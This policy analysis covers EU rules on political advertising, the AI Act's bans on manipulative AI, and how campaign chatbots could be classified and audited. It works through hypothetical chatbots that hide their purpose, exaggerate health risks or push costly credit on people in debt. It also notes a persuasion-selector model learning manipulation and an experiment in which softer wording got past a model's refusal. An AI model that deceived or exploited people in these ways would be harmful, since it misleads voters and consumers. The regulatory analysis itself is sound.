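Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU, and did so on 22 September 2025. Meta followed on 6 October. TikTok had banned political ads worldwide in 2019. Meta blamed "an untenable level of complexity and legal uncertainty" in *Prohibiting Ads About Social Issues, Elections or Politics* (Sours, 2025). Google had objected that the EU's definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably to so many ads, and that good data on local elections were lacking.

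These complaints had some merit. Whether an ad is designed to influence a law depends on its content, timing, audience and sponsor, which software can easily misjudge. The law firm Osborne Clarke noted that the Commission published its final guidelines on 8 October 2025, two days before the rules took effect and two days after Meta had left the market. An opinion article in Euronews (2025) argued that the law had grown far beyond its original aims of dealing with foreign interference and inconsistent national rules. However, although leaving the market spared Google and Meta the consent forms and notices, they still have to decide which ads are political in order to ban them.

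In its draft guidance, the European Commission called refusing to carry political ads a "commercial choice" and noted that some duties remain, such as asking advertisers whether their ads are political. It has since set up a website listing election dates, which partly answers Google's complaint about local data. The regulation does not force any company to sell political ads; it only stops national governments from banning them on transparency grounds. In *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU*, the monitoring group Who Targets Me calls for the EU to prevent platforms from discriminating against political advertisers, which it expects would mean weakening existing law.

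Charities have complained that Meta's ban goes further than the regulation. Meta also excludes ads about "social issues", even if they have nothing to do with an election or a bill. In *EU Regulation on Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising*, a guide for charities and campaign groups, Calabrese (2026) reports that Facebook froze some of these groups' existing campaigns. Some groups found they could ask people to "donate to organisation X" but not to "support our work on climate change". Others turned to advertising branded merchandise, which Meta allows. Meta's offices in different countries gave inconsistent advice, and some groups feared they would have to lay off staff without online fundraising. These reports come from the groups themselves and don't show how common the problems are.

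Small parties had a similar complaint. Denk's head of communications told Bloomberg that Meta had created "an online level playing field" that had now disappeared. Larger parties lost more advertising, measured by total spending. In eight of the ten EU countries in the AlgoSoc article, centre-left and centre-right parties together accounted for at least half of the political spending on Meta. But large parties can also buy television time and count on press coverage, so a small party may lose a larger share of its audience.

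### Elections since the withdrawal

The Dutch general election of October 2025 was an early test of the new notices. The AlgoSoc researcher examined 65 campaigns on a transparency website that the Dutch media industry had set up. Only 43 disclosed which media they had used. The €2.4 million campaign of D66, the election's biggest spender, did not. Most notices also failed to explain which data the campaign had used to choose its audience. In this election, the regulation produced less usable information than Meta's and Google's old archives had. Google had also deleted seven years of European political ads when it withdrew.

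Political ads soon reappeared on Meta. Before the Dutch local elections of March 2026, University of Amsterdam researchers reviewed about 7,000 paid Facebook and Instagram ads by hand. More than 500 came from parties or candidates, and many stayed online for almost a week, according to Dutch News' *Meta’s own ban on political advertising “is not working”*. Fabio Votta, one of the researchers, pointed out that accounts can identify themselves as political parties, so Meta should have recognised these ads easily.

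In Hungary, government bodies, politicians from the ruling party Fidesz and their allies paid for 87% of the €10.6 million spent on political ads on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025, according to Political Capital's *The Houdini Ads*. EDMO's *The Houdini Ads* reported that the total volume of political ads then fell, but some continued. Government ads portrayed opponents as "puppets of the West", and both platforms classed these ads as non-political.

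The remaining ads were almost entirely from one side. Liberties' *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) reports that from 1 January to 11 February 2026, pages linked to Fidesz ran 456 ads, the Democratic Coalition ran one and TISZA, the main opposition party, ran none. Meta had classified 31% of the Fidesz ads as political by 13 February and 71% three days later. When a platform enforces a ban late, the party most willing to ignore it benefits. The ban may not explain why TISZA ran no ads, though, since the opposition had spent little on ads before it.

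Anonymous advertisers also used AI. In *The Enforcement Gap*, Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues (2026) followed four Facebook pages that ran 662 ads with AI-generated videos in one constituency of about 76,000 registered voters. Two pages showed soldiers dying in war, a theme close to the government's campaign. The other two posed as supporters of small opposition parties and attacked the TISZA candidate, who nonetheless won the seat. Meta removed many of the ads, but the operators kept reposting the same videos, and one page had an ad running every day for 50 days. One ad reached more than 150,000 Facebook accounts, about twice the number of registered voters, so many of the people who saw it must have lived elsewhere.

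Researchers monitoring the election reported a wide range of ads to the platforms. Meta removed 61% of those that Political Capital reported. Google removed none of the 15 ads reported to it and did not reply in writing, although Meta had taken down nearly identical ads. In Cyprus, one candidate kept advertising on Meta after 19 violations, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*. In both countries, the researchers blamed Meta's practice of judging ads one by one without acting against the advertiser.

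Governments have been slow too. In January 2026 a media group asked Hungary's Justice Ministry which authority enforced the regulation and what the penalties were. The ministry replied that it had no data on the matter, and Liberties concluded that Hungary had neither an authority nor penalties. An anonymous advertiser there could lose an ad but could not be fined.

All these studies count ads, so they don't show how many voters a party could no longer reach or whether it lost votes as a result. The AlgoSoc researcher expects money to move to paid influencers and PR firms, where it is harder to trace. A texting chatbot would be another way to reach voters without the platforms, and the Yes committee would have more reason to use one now that it cannot buy ads on Facebook.

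### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms, also restricts targeting in all ads, political or not. Even with the user's consent, platforms may not target ads by profiling people with sensitive data, or target ads at children using any profiling. Regulation 2024/900 goes further for political ads by requiring consent to use non-sensitive personal data and by binding campaigns as well as platforms.

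The European Commission itself has misused data about people's political and religious views. In 2023 it ran ads on X in the Netherlands promoting its proposed law against online child abuse material, and excluded users whose interests suggested Eurosceptic or Christian views. The EU's data protection supervisor reprimanded it in December 2024.

Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also keep a public archive of all their ads for a year after each last appeared. The archive must show who paid for each ad, which groups it was meant for and how many people it reached. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the act, partly because X's archive was slow to use and left out what the ads contained and who paid for them. The Commission also cited X's misleading blue check marks and its obstruction of researchers.

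These archives become less complete when platforms withdraw from political advertising. When a platform removes an ad for breaking its rules, the act requires it to replace the ad's content and the payer's name in the archive with the reason for removal. A platform that bans political ads must therefore remove the details researchers need about the ads it catches, and the ads it misses carry no political label. According to Liberties, Meta still displays removed ads behind a warning, but Google deletes them. Liberties wants the new European archive to include ads removed under such bans.

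An unlabelled political ad may be illegal content under the act. Freshfields' *The EU's Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising Regulation* points out that platforms might then have to act when somebody reports one, even if they did not publish it as an ad. This could help with paid influencers, whose posts earn the platform no fee.

### American bills against microtargeting

Members of Congress have proposed similar limits. In 2020 Representative Anna Eshoo introduced the Banning Microtargeted Political Ads Act, and Representative David Cicilline introduced the Protecting Democracy from Disinformation Act, but neither became law. Google had already adopted a comparable limit in late 2019, according to *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025).

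| Rule | Targeting it allows |
|---|---|
| Regulation 2024/900 | Non-sensitive data that people supplied themselves, with their explicit consent |
| Eshoo's bill | State, municipality or congressional district; other data only if people opt in |
| Cicilline's bill | Age, gender and location |
| Google's 2019 rule | Age, gender and general location |

Eshoo's exception for location would have suited the toll referendum well. The Yes committee could have advertised to the whole city without asking for consent, but it could not have singled out car owners. The EU's rule is stricter for local campaigns and more lenient for any campaign that can persuade people to consent. Eshoo's bill applied to online platforms, so it probably would not have covered a campaign texting voters from its own list.

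Any American ban would also have to survive a First Amendment challenge, whereas European governments have more freedom to restrict political advertising. According to *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's complete ban on political advertising on television partly because of the "immediate and powerful effect" of broadcasting. That reasoning may not apply to an ad on a phone, which a voter can scroll past. The court's other reason was that wealthy groups could buy disproportionate influence over the debate, and this applies just as well online.

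## The EU's ban on manipulative AI

A campaign could follow all the EU's rules on political advertising, which govern who pays for a message and who receives it, and still manipulate people. Article 5 of the AI Act deals with manipulation directly. Since 2 February 2025, point (a) has banned AI systems that manipulate or deceive people into significantly harmful decisions, and point (b) has banned systems that harm people by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply to providers and deployers in politics, health and commerce. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide turnover if that is more, which is over twice the maximum for leaving out an AI-identity label.

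Few persuasion campaigns are likely to break either ban, even if they lie, mainly because both bans require significant harm and a changed vote may not qualify.

### What point (a) requires

The ban applies only if an AI system uses a certain kind of technique that materially distorts people's behaviour, leading them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The act leaves most of these terms undefined, so the detail comes from *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. Like the Commission's guidelines on labels, they do not bind the courts.

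The ban applies only to techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add the other two, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

Subliminal techniques influence people without their noticing, for example through images that flash past too quickly to see. The Commission also lists "misdirection", which means drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. On a broad reading, that might cover a chatbot that keeps talking about clean air so that a voter won't think about commuters. But a court would probably not call this subliminal, because the voter can see everything the chatbot writes and can ask about commuters at any time.

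Purposefully manipulative techniques aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, often by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. A technique can qualify even if no human intended the manipulation. The Commission points out that a system can learn manipulative behaviour from its training data, or because that behaviour earned good ratings during training. A campaign that uses a second model to select the most persuasive draft reply, as in the *Science* study, runs a similar risk, because the selector might come to favour guilt or false urgency even if the instructions mentioned neither.

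A technique is deceptive if it presents false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. The Commission does not usually count a language model's accidental errors as deceptive if the provider has warned users about them and built in safeguards. This exception does not cover systems meant for or used in sensitive areas, such as health and elections. The toll committee and the health agency would therefore find it harder than the shop to excuse false claims as accidental.

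The distortion must be substantial. In the European Commission's view, people can make an informed decision only if they understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. A technique that seriously reduces this understanding causes substantial distortion, whether or not anyone intended it to. The EU's Court of Justice has held in consumer cases that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision.

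One condition of the ban is that people would otherwise have decided differently. For this, the Commission borrows from consumer law, under which an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision, and can act before anyone has made a bad choice.

The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To decide whether it is significant, authorities should consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort are not usually significant. The harm can fall on someone other than the person the system influenced, as when a chatbot incites a user to attack a neighbour. The harm must also be reasonably foreseeable, and providers and deployers can protect themselves by taking sensible precautions. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model should build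 in safeguards and forbid banned uses in its terms, and a campaign should not bypass those safeguards.

### Lawful persuasion

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason. The European Commission describes persuasion as being open about the system's objectives and how it works, giving people accurate information, and respecting their ability to weigh it and choose for themselves. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense.

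Much ordinary campaigning does not fully fit that description of persuasion. The toll chatbot and Emma, for example, do not explain their objectives. But Article 5 bans only systems that meet all of its conditions, so a large range of influence can fall short of the Commission's ideal, and may be unfair, without violating it.

Free and informed consent can make an otherwise manipulative technique acceptable. The Commission gives the example of a language-learning app that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn faster. If the app is open about this and users freely agree, it is not manipulative. A campaign could hardly use this defence, since few voters would agree to let a chatbot influence them in ways they could not notice.

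Following other laws also helps a campaign stay within the bounds of lawful persuasion. The Commission expects the consent rules for political advertising to keep the targeting of voters within those bounds. That is reasonable for the choice of audience, but consent has little bearing on the message, since a campaign could get every voter's consent to use their data and then lie to them.

The Commission considers covert exploitation manipulative, but not advertising in itself or the use of AI to fit an advertisement to a customer's preferences. A shop may analyse customers' emotions to improve its service if they know about it, but a system that secretly detects when a customer's mood makes them likely to overpay is manipulative.

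### Exploiting age, disability or hardship

Point (b) protects people whose age, disability, or social or economic situation makes them easier to influence. It applies when an AI system exploits that vulnerability, materially distorts their behaviour, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It does not require a manipulative or deceptive technique, or proof that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. Lawmakers assumed that these people are already less able to protect themselves.

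A campaign can use people's age without exploiting it. The health agency writes to people over 65 to help them, because flu is more dangerous at their age. A system would be exploiting their age if it sold them unnecessary insurance because some were losing their mental sharpness.

The economic category includes extreme poverty and can include temporary difficulties such as unemployment or excessive debt. Loneliness does not count, because it can happen to anyone, although exploiting it might violate point (a). The European Commission also excludes targeting by general signs of wealth, such as someone's phone model. Targeting by postcode can count if the postcodes closely match a vulnerable group, as when a lender uses them to advertise predatory loans to people in desperate financial trouble.

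### Six chatbots under the test

The table applies the bans to the three invented campaigns and a harsher version of each.

| Chatbot | Technique or exploitation | Distorted decision | Significant harm | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toll chatbot that makes true but one-sided claims | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Allowed |
| Toll chatbot that hides its purpose | Yes, if it lies about it | Probably | Doubtful | Probably allowed |
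| Vaccination chatbot with checked answers | No | No | No | Allowed |
| Vaccination chatbot that exaggerates the danger of flu | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Usually allowed |
| Emma, who favours the higher margin between equally suitable machines | Arguable | Slight | No | Allowed |
| Emma, who pushes expensive credit on people in debt | Yes, under point (b) | Probably | Yes, if the cost is serious | Probably banned |

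"Allowed" here means only that Article 5 does not forbid the chatbot. Emma still needs a label identifying it as an AI, for instance, and giving it a human name without that label could count as deceptive. That deception would not be enough for a ban, because the customer ends up with a machine that suits her just as well.

Suppose the committee instructs the toll chatbot to hide its purpose, and the chatbot tells a suspicious voter that it is a neutral information service. That is a false statement about a fact she would want to know. If the chatbot merely failed to mention its purpose, the case that it deceived her would be weaker, especially if the committee's name appeared in the first text.

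In the British labelling experiment, the chatbot had half the effect on people who were told its purpose and that it had been ordered to hide that purpose. An authority could use such a result to argue that hiding the purpose distorts voters' decisions. But it would also have to show significant harm, which it probably couldn't do.

The exaggerating vaccination chatbot is a clearer case of deception. It might tell a healthy woman of 70 that one in five unvaccinated people her age die of flu each winter. The false figure prevents her from weighing the risks properly, and she may book an appointment only because of it. But her doctor would recommend the vaccine anyway, and the only harm may be a sore arm.

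The European Commission gives the similar example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It considers the chatbot lawful under Article 5 because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and outweighed by the health benefit. The ban therefore leaves health agencies considerable freedom to deceive people for their own good.

This freedom has limits. A frightened patient with a severe allergy to the vaccine might have the injection anyway, or someone else might suffer serious and lasting anxiety. An agency that writes to 80,000 people should foresee a few such cases and take precautions, such as having the chatbot ask about allergies. If it took no precautions and someone was seriously harmed, the ban could apply. Even then, the agency might not face a fine, because each EU country decides how far its public bodies can be fined under the act.

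The sales assistant that targets people in debt is the most likely to break the law. It might identify a customer who has missed several payments and persuade her to buy a €1,200 fridge on expensive credit when a €400 one would do. The shop would be exploiting her financial trouble, and the debt could seriously harm her. If the assistant only steered her towards a fridge that cost €10 more, it would still be exploiting her, but the harm would be too small for the ban to apply.

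### Is a changed vote a harm?

The European Commission does not say directly whether manipulating voters counts as significant harm, and none of its examples for the two bans involves a manipulated vote. Its main categories of harm concern people's health, property and money. It adds that these harms may combine with wider harm to society, and that authorities should consider indirect and systemic effects. The act also names democracy among the values it protects. A regulator could therefore argue that deceiving thousands of voters is a significant harm even if none of them loses any money.

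The wording of the ban makes it difficult to count a changed vote as a harm in itself. If it were one, every deceptive campaign that changed votes would meet the harm condition. The condition would then exclude none of these campaigns, and lawmakers presumably meant it to exclude some. The Commission also treats damage to the way people form opinions as part of the distortion, not as the resulting harm.

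Even a chatbot that gave voters the wrong polling date might escape the ban. Those voters would lose their chance to vote, which most people would call a serious harm, but they wouldn't lose their health or money. A chatbot that incited voters to attack election officials would be much easier to ban because the physical harm is clear.

### Proving that people would have decided otherwise

Because the ballot is secret, an authority cannot check how people who talked to a chatbot voted, so it would have to rely on experiments to judge the chatbot's effect. With a shop's chatbot, it can compare what customers bought before and after the chatbot appeared.

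A good test would give some people the campaign's chatbot and others the same chatbot without the suspect instruction. Comparing the chatbot with no conversation would exaggerate the manipulation, since some of the effect would come from honest arguments. The authority would need the chatbot's instructions and the version of the model the campaign used. It would also have to show that paid participants respond much as voters do at home.

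The results would still be an average. If the deception changed two votes in every hundred, the other 98 people would have voted the same way without it, and the committee could argue that the average voter's decision had not changed. This defence might fail, because in consumer law an authority does not have to show that a practice affected any particular percentage of people. The European Commission also allows authorities to consider specific individuals when a system tailors its influence closely to each person. But Article 5 uses the word "causing" to describe the effect on people's decisions, and a court might want stronger proof of this than the Commission does, particularly when the fines are so large.

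### Small harms to many people

Suppose Emma tricks 50,000 customers into paying €20 too much each. The shop gains €1 million, but no customer loses much. The Commission says that the number of people affected is relevant to whether harm is significant, but also that the effects on individuals should be significant in every case. If a court took the second statement literally, the shop could cheat any number of customers without breaking the ban, as long as it took only a little from each.

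A referendum is different because a few votes can impose a large cost on other people. Suppose 800 deceived voters decide the result and the toll costs 30,000 commuters €1,000 a year each. That is a significant amount for many households, and point (a) covers harm to people who never spoke to the chatbot. This is probably the best argument for applying the ban to the toll committee.

The argument is still not very convincing. The authority would have to show that Yes won because of the deception rather than the committee's honest arguments. It would also have to treat the toll as a harm, although the city could lawfully introduce it and other residents would get cleaner air. Regulators would in effect be judging the policy that voters had just approved. They could avoid this if Article 5 treated the deception itself as the wrong, but it doesn't.

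(The act separately classes AI systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties rather than a ban.)

### The case for a narrow ban

The European Commission argues that authorities should read the bans narrowly because breaches interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the highest fines. A committee with a budget of €500,000 could in theory be fined 70 times that amount. If leaving out the other side's best argument counted as a violation, nearly every campaign would be at risk, and a government could threaten the ones it disliked. A human canvasser could still make the same one-sided case, since the ban applies only to AI.

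Other laws can also apply where the narrow ban does not. *Rapport vedtaget i henhold til artikel 112, stk. 1* (2026), the European Commission's first review of the banned practices, describes the bans as mainly filling gaps in existing EU law. Consumer law, for example, does not require significant harm, so a shop that does not breach Article 5 may still be liable for misleading its customers.

This defence is stronger for commerce than for elections. Consumer law does not protect people as voters, and the EU's rules on political advertising mainly concern sponsors and targeting, not whether a message is true. National election laws may forbid some false statements, but the EU has no general rule against using a chatbot to win votes with lies. The harm condition therefore leaves a gap in elections that other EU laws do not fill.

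Lawmakers could fill this gap with a more specific ban. On 2 December 2026, a new part of Article 5 took effect against AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people. The ban, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), depends on whether the person gave explicit consent and does not require proof of significant harm. A similarly precise rule could forbid a campaign chatbot from denying that it is campaigning. An authority could test compliance by asking the chatbot whether it is campaigning, without having to work out how anyone would have voted.

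### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have published a fine or a finding of a breach under either manipulation ban by early December 2026. Either was unlikely in the first 18 months, because the bans applied from February 2025 but the rules for enforcing them started only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's review. In May 2026 governments were still naming the authorities responsible, although the deadline was August 2025. Most of the countries that took part in the review saw no need to change the list of bans, largely because they had little experience of using it.

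Denmark has gone further than most. In September 2026 its digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices, including in telemarketing. The inspections may not have concerned manipulation. According to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, the agency enforces five of the act's bans, including one on software that reads employees' emotions at work, an issue that could easily arise in a call centre.

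*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules concerned incidents at AI laboratories rather than persuasion. Authorities can investigate manipulation on their own initiative, and anyone with reason to suspect a breach can complain to them. A customer who has run up debts after talking to Emma can at least show what she bought and what it cost, but a voter who never sees the toll chatbot's instructions may not know that she has anything to complain about.

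## Testing and auditing AI built to influence voters

The AI Act's ban on manipulation will rarely affect an election campaign, but the act also regulates AI that tries to win votes lawfully. Point 8(b) of Annex III classifies such systems as high-risk, so from 2 December 2027 their makers will have to test and document them before launch. Makers assess their own systems, and no rule specifically requires anyone to measure how much a chatbot influences voters or to publish the result.

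### Which systems count

Point 8(b) covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. They are included because of the risk of "undue external interference with the right to vote" (recital 62 of the act). The category excludes systems whose output voters never see directly, such as software for planning rallies.

Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May. Point 8(b) covers a system if its maker specifically intends it to affect how people vote or whether they vote, so it includes a chatbot that discourages voting. It doesn't matter whether the system works, or whether a party or an advocacy group uses it. Local referendums count, so the toll chatbot is covered. If the same chatbot argued for a toll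 when no vote was planned, it would fall outside point 8(b), as the vaccination chatbot and Emma do.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples on both sides of the line.

| System | Classification |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that talks to voters to win support for a candidate or policy | High-risk |
| Software that optimises who sees a political ad | High-risk |
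| AI that asks voters for their views and recommends a party | High-risk |
| Tool that drafts slogans for party staff to review and send out | Not high-risk |
| Software that predicts which past donors will give again | Not high-risk |
| Election authority's neutral chatbot about voting times and places | Not high-risk |
| Tool that checks the tone of campaign texts people have written | Covered, but the maker can claim an exemption |

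The exemption in the last row covers systems that do minor tasks, unless they profile people. The maker decides whether its system qualifies, but must enter it in the EU database even if it does.

As with the slogan tool, the toll committee could have an AI draft every reply and a member of staff press "send", then argue that voters were never directly exposed to the AI. This argument is risky because the Commission's draft also states that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. Approving thousands of replies in a few seconds each is very different from reviewing a slogan once before printing it. A regulator could reasonably treat the committee's system as a chatbot with a human operator, though the draft does not discuss this case.

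The Commission treats AI systems that work together as a single system, so a chatbot split into one model that drafts replies and another that picks the most persuasive one would still count as a single high-risk system.

### What the maker and the campaign must do

The maker must manage the system's risks for as long as the system is in use. Under Article 9, the maker must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse, and reduce them to a level it judges acceptable. It must also test the system before launch against measures and limits it has set in advance.

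The act requires these measures to suit the system's purpose but does not name them. A maker could test how often the toll chatbot crashes or insults people but not how often it misleads them. A regulator might object that such tests are unsuitable for a system meant to win votes, but nobody has to show the regulator the tests before launch.

The maker must also write technical documentation, for which smaller firms may use a simplified form, and build the system to keep logs automatically. Under Article 26, the campaign must appoint competent, trained people with the authority to oversee the chatbot, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months unless other laws, such as data protection law, require otherwise. It must also stop using the chatbot and tell the authorities if it has reason to think the chatbot presents a serious risk. The overseers don't have to read every message,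 so the toll committee could have one trained person check a sample of conversations and switch the chatbot off if necessary.

Self-assessment is the standard procedure for election systems, whichever company makes them. Article 43 requires an internal check, with no outside body, for every Annex III category except biometrics, which includes face recognition. The maker then signs a declaration that the system complies with the act and adds the CE mark, which is also used on other products, such as toys.

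The European Commission can require outside assessment instead of self-assessment. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether enough qualified assessors exist. The EU's new list of specialisms for assessors includes biometric systems from Annex III but has no category for election systems.

Before launch, the maker must also register the system in an EU database. Annex VIII requires the public entry to include the system's purpose, a short description of its data and operating logic, the declaration of compliance and the manual for deployers. The entry does not include the test results or the instructions a campaign gives its chatbot. The manual must state the system's level of accuracy, so a reader might find one figure there, but the act does not define accuracy for a chatbot that argues one side of a referendum.

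Under Article 49, a deployer has to register its use of the system only if it is a public authority or acts for one. Article 27 requires public bodies and private providers of public services, but not ordinary campaigns, to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. If the city council used the chatbot to promote the toll, it would have to register that use and assess those effects, but the Yes committee would not have to do either. As a result, a voter who looked up the texting company's product might not learn that the committee was using it.

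### The delay until December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months because technical standards were late and governments had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. A toll referendum in the spring of 2027 would take place before any of these duties applied.

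If a company puts a campaign chatbot on the market before 2 December 2027, the duties do not apply until the chatbot's design changes significantly. Until then, the company can keep selling it without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but products sold to private campaigns have no such deadline. This gives companies a reason to launch early. The exemption may not last long in practice, because companies often replace the model inside a chatbot, and a new model could well count as a significant change.

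The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, as with most of the best-known general assistants. National authorities supervise companies that build their chatbots on another company's model, which is the likely arrangement for the toll referendum. A national authority that suspects one of the AI Office's systems can ask the office to act, but the office has up to four months to reply, by which time many campaigns would be over.

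### General chatbots and the test of purpose

Voters can also ask a general assistant such as ChatGPT about the toll. The assistant could influence more votes than the committee's chatbot and still not count as high-risk, because its maker did not intend it to influence elections.

In an earlier analysis, the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of groups that promote democracy, argued that the act's requirement of intention made it very difficult to class any AI system as high-risk on account of elections. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) welcomes the European Commission's draft as much broader than expected, but asks for a clearer rule on general chatbots.

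In the draft, a general assistant stays outside the category if it has "sufficient safeguards", such as refusing to give voting advice or offering only neutral facts about elections. EPD infers that an assistant without such safeguards could count as a voting-advice tool. EPD complains that this point is hard to find in the text, and that the draft does not explain how far it extends or which safeguards are enough. EPD also wants the category to include systems that analyse voters' data if the results are used directly in messages to voters.

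According to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, if a company presents a general assistant as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the company's marketing promotes them.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that an organisation may also take on the provider's duties if it turns a general system to a high-risk use. The toll committee could do this by writing its own instructions for a general assistant. The assistant's original maker would then have to give the committee documentation, information about known faults and access for testing. If the maker had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, however, the committee would have to test the chatbot without the maker's help.

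There is a good case for keeping the test of purpose, because a maker has to know before launch which rules apply. At that point it can state what a product is for but can't predict how many votes the product will change. The effect also depends on the deployer. In the experiments on persuasion, the same fact-heavy instructions made one model more persuasive and another less persuasive.

A test based on what a system can do would cover too much, since almost any current language model can argue for a road toll. Some companies object that the Commission's draft already has this result. Dantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, replies that they misread the draft, because a company can stay outside the high-risk category by genuinely limiting high-risk uses. Without this option, many companies would probably make their assistants refuse every political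 question, and a voter who wanted to know what the toll would cost her would lose a useful source of information.

The test of purpose works badly against a company that hides what its product is for. If a general assistant had secret instructions to promote the toll, its manual and advertising would contain nothing about elections. Authorities could discover the purpose only from the instructions or from a pattern in the answers.

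Inspectors could also check whether a company's exclusion of political uses works by asking its assistant to campaign for the toll in a hundred different wordings and counting how often it agrees. In the British labelling experiment, slightly softer wording stopped a model from refusing, and a company should not be able to rely on a safeguard that fails this easily.

### Checks on models and platforms

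Makers of the most capable general-purpose models face a separate check. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control over AI. The manipulation risk covers models that could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, especially through long conversations in which people do not notice the influence. Signatories report their assessments to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

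Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, and the Digital Omnibus confirms that it creates no legal presumption that a company complies with the act. An assessment of a model also reveals little about a particular campaign, because it does not cover the instructions the campaign gives the model.

AI laboratories have taken different positions on persuasion in their safety policies. In December 2023, OpenAI made it one of four risks to track, and one of its tests compared its models' arguments with those of people on the Reddit forum r/changemyview. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025, saying it would address the problem through its rules for users, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework in September 2025.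 Anthropic published a persuasion test in 2024 but left persuasion out of its safety commitments that October because it considered the subject too poorly understood.

OpenAI's decision is defensible to the extent that the danger comes from how campaigns use a model. But the company still needs to know how persuasive its models are to judge how much effort to spend on enforcing its rules. Because it signed the code, it must also give the AI Office an assessment of manipulation, whatever its own policy covers.

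The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors examine, among other things, whether the company has properly assessed and reduced risks to elections. Companies may remove confidential information before publishing the reports, the first of which appeared in late 2024. These audits can cover an assistant built into a large social network, but not a chatbot that contacts voters by text message. They are also too infrequent to catch a problem during a campaign that lasts a few weeks.

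### What an audit of the toll chatbot would measure

An auditor could measure the toll chatbot's effect as the large persuasion experiments did, by collecting ratings before and after the conversation and using a control group. Here, the control group would chat about something unrelated. Participants would be eligible voters in the city, or similar people elsewhere.

The number of people needed depends on how small an effect the auditor wants to find. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, which means that about two-thirds of people fall within 25 points of the average if the ratings follow a bell curve. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. In the standard formula, these two choices correspond to the numbers 0.84 and 1.96:

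People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 3² ≈ 1,090

The whole test would need about 2,180 people. Halving the difference to be found would quadruple that number.

| Difference the auditor wants to find | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | About 100 | About 200 |
| 3 points | About 1,090 | About 2,180 |
| 1 point | About 9,800 | About 19,600 |
| Effects on car owners and others that differ by 3 points | About 2,180 | About 8,720 |

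The last row needs four groups because the auditor has to compare car owners who talked to the chatbot with car owners who didn't, and make the same comparison among people who don't own cars. With 2,180 people split equally among these groups, the auditor could reliably detect a gap of 6 points but not 3. The auditor can save money by adjusting for people's first ratings. If these have a correlation of 0.7 with the final ratings, the basic test needs only about 560 people per group.

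A chatbot with good arguments might move people by 10 points, so a large effect would not by itself mean that it had done anything wrong. The European Commission's draft describes political influence as legitimate if it complies with the law. To find out how much the instruction about the outer districts matters, the auditor would need a third group of 1,090 people. They would talk to the same chatbot without that instruction, so it could mention the cost to commuters unprompted. If they moved 3 points less towards Yes than people who talked to the committee's version, the auditor could attribute the difference to the instruction.

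**Accuracy.** The auditor could choose 400 of the conversations at random and have fact-checkers check one random claim from each. If 90% of those claims were accurate, the true figure for all the conversations would probably be within 3 percentage points of that. Checking 400 claims from ten long conversations would be less reliable, because a chatbot tends to repeat its mistakes within a conversation.

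This check would miss the toll chatbot's main fault, which is omission. Some testers should therefore ask directly what the toll will cost someone who drives in from an outer district. Others should ask only general questions, so that the auditor can see how often the chatbot mentions the cost unprompted. If it answers the first group truthfully but almost never mentions the cost to the second, the committee's instructions are working as intended, and voters who don't know to ask about the cost are missing important information.

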